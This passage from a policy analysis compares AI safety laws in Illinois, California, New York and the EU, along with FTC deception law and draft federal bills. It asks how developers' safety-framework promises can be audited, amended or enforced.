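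Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the main difference from the California and New York laws. The audit and framework requirements begin on January 1, 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic therefore couldn't hire Goodfire while holding a stake in it. It is less clear whether Anthropic could hire Accenture, because a joint sales business may or may not count as a financial interest.

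The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general is also entitled only to a redacted copy, so the auditor may know more about a violation than the official who could penalize it.

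Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the framework rules, including the duty to follow its own framework, but they don't have to judge whether its thresholds are sensible. A developer that skips its first audit faces a fine of at most $1 million, which could be less than the cost of a thorough audit.

The law also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement covers names, addresses and ownership, not safety. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

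### California's rules for auditors

California enacted two laws on auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognizes as competent to assess AI risks. These auditors can charge market rates, but their fees must not depend on their findings. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that met a recognized standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

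Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They can't audit systems they helped to build, or negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. Anyone who held a job there with material responsibility for the subject of the audit has to wait 12 months. The audit report must disclose important gaps in the evidence and access the auditor received, which would help readers of heavily redacted reviews.

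A covered audit is one that assesses controls needed to comply with state law. Because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, that definition might include the yearly review of its own compliance that Anthropic already commissions. California currently has rules for auditors but doesn't require developers to have their safety frameworks audited.

### The European Union's power to stop a release

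The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties come from the Act itself, so a developer can't reduce them by rewriting its framework.

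The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. They commit to continue developing, using or selling a model only if its risks are acceptable. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

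The European Commission can disagree with a developer's judgement. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million for refusing.

The Commission has the most power over models on the European market. Its authority is much less certain over models that a developer uses only internally, which is where the risks from automated research would begin.

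### A developer that deletes its promise to pause

Suppose a large developer has promised in its published framework to pause training if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. On June 1, its newest model crosses the threshold. The developer deletes the promise on June 3 and starts training a more capable model on June 5. On July 2, it publishes the revised framework and explains that it dropped the promise because its rivals haven't paused.

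The developer has probably complied with SB 53. The law allows it to materially change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the statute sets no standard for the justification. Outsiders might learn about the deletion only after almost a month of training. A prosecutor could argue that the old promise remained binding until the developer published its replacement, but the statute is unclear on this.

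If the developer had started training on June 2, before it changed the framework, it would have broken the law. Whether the developer complied depends on two dates in its records, which outsiders can't normally see. An audit has a real advantage here because an Illinois auditor could check those dates. But the auditor would have no reason to report a violation if the developer deleted the promise before it started training.

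Even a proven violation might cost a developer little. In the earlier game between two developers, launching early was worth $45 million. With a 30 percent chance of being caught, a $1 million fine adds an expected cost of $300,000. California would have to count at least 150 separate violations, and fine each the maximum, before the expected penalty matched the gain. The fine alone would not change the decision to launch early, though lawsuits or damage to the company's reputation could cost more.

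The New York and Illinois laws have the same 30-day rule. In Europe, a developer that deleted the promise would still have a duty to mitigate systemic risk. If it had signed the code, it would also have to give the Commission's AI Office the new framework and explain the change. The Commission could keep the new model off the market if it considered the risk too high, but it would find it harder to stop the training.

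In February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It published the new policy with a long explanation, so the amendment rule did not prevent the change. It is also unclear whether California law ever covered that promise, which was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. A developer can therefore keep its ambitious promises out of the document it writes to comply with the law.

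Legislators could fix part of this without choosing thresholds themselves by requiring developers to give 90 days' public notice before weakening their frameworks. The developer in the example could still abandon its promise, but not as soon as the promise became inconvenient. Someone other than the developer would have to approve any exception for urgent corrections.

### Can a broken promise be deceptive?

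American law already prohibits companies from deceiving consumers, even where no AI-specific law applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have could therefore be liable, even though it never had to promise that safeguard.

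The FTC has often applied the theory to privacy policies. In 2004, it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. The FTC also objected that the company had then changed its policy and applied the new version to information collected under the old one. Rewriting a public promise therefore doesn't always end a company's obligations.

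The comparison between Gateway and a deleted promise to pause is weaker than it looks. Gateway's customers had already handed over their information, while an AI company's customers can cancel a subscription when the policy changes. The FTC would also need to show that the promise mattered to customers, who may have chosen the model for its price or abilities. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not customers. A promise that the company made sincerely and later withdrew openly was also not necessarily deceptive.

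The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it. An order that required an AI developer to keep specified safeguards would be much harder to abandon than a safety framework, because the company couldn't rewrite the order alone.

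The state laws deal with deception more directly. They prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show that any customer relied on them. But they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which could make borderline cases difficult. A court might well accept, for example, that Anthropic acted in good faith when it described an estimate of 1.97 as below two.

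An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. An inquiry lets the agency demand documents that voluntary evaluators may never see, though it is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

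On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and creates no legal penalty. If a company falsely tells customers that it complies, however, the FTC could treat that statement like any other false claim.

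Congress has considered stronger measures. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems.

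The draft's penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer that broke a promise to wait six weeks could owe up to $42 million for a single violation, if each of those days counted. That is close to the $45 million it would gain in the game, but the chance of escaping detection would still make cheating attractive.

In exchange, the draft would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. The audit rules and this freeze would then both expire unless Congress renewed them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If the freeze covered Illinois' audit law, developers would face stricter federal audits for three years and might then face none until the state law resumed.

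Senate negotiators have discussed adding the missing power to stop a release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. It would also impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. This duty would apply even to a developer with a framework that commits it to nothing, but a court might not rule on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable until after someone was hurt.

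These drafts face a new Congress in January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear how the party will approach AI. Some incoming House committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would take over part of their work. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster.

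### The case against legal thresholds

A computation threshold written into law can quickly become obsolete. If developers triple the efficiency of their algorithms every year, after two years they could match the abilities of a 10²⁶-operation model with a ninth of the computation, and the new model would fall outside the state laws. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be equally dangerous.

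These laws use the amount of computation used to train a model to decide which developers to regulate, not which models are dangerous. The leading companies' newest models will probably stay above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must also review the definitions every year from 2027, although only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold. Letting developers set their own capability thresholds also keeps those thresholds up to date, but it lets developers choose ones that suit them.

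Large developers may also shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This could mean the rules are reasonable, or that they require little beyond what OpenAI already does. SB 813 also became weaker on its way through the legislature. An earlier version, summarized in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission to set audit standards. Under the final law, an agency develops criteria after consulting working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

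Excluding the industry would deprive the state of people who understand the technology. A better protection is to keep industry members from outnumbering everyone else and to publish their advice. SB 813 requires the working groups to include AI safety experts and the agency to report the groups' findings to the legislature, but it doesn't specify how many seats each side gets.

The burden on small companies is less of a problem under the state laws, because a developer with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need a framework or an audit. If it trains a frontier model, it still has to publish basic information and report critical incidents. But a company with billions from investors and few customers could train a very dangerous model and avoid the main duties. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might need further regulation later. A test based on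 spending as well as revenue would cover such a company without affecting most start-ups.

Companies also object to following different rules in every state. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation. Her concern is fair for AI law in general but weaker for safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonized and effectively a national standard. A company can use largely the same framework in all three states, though the deadlines for reporting incidents differ.

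Making promises enforceable also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to a six-week delay can be fined for waiting only five, while one that commits only to "consider appropriate measures" can hardly be found in violation. This seems a more serious problem than the patchwork, and auditing compliance could make it worse. The remedy is a legal minimum that applies whatever developers promise, such as the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk. But regulators then have to decide how much mitigation is enough, which requires expertise that the state laws mostly leave to the companies.

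### Enforcement so far

There are no public reports of a penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months, or of a European fine under the rules for general-purpose models. New York's law has not taken effect, and Illinois' audits are more than a year away. The lack of penalties could mean that developers have complied, that authorities haven't detected violations, or that investigations are still confidential.

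The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was the clearest public test of California's requirement that AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The attorney general would have had to prove what an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity for its next model by rewriting the sentence, and would have 30 days to explain the change.
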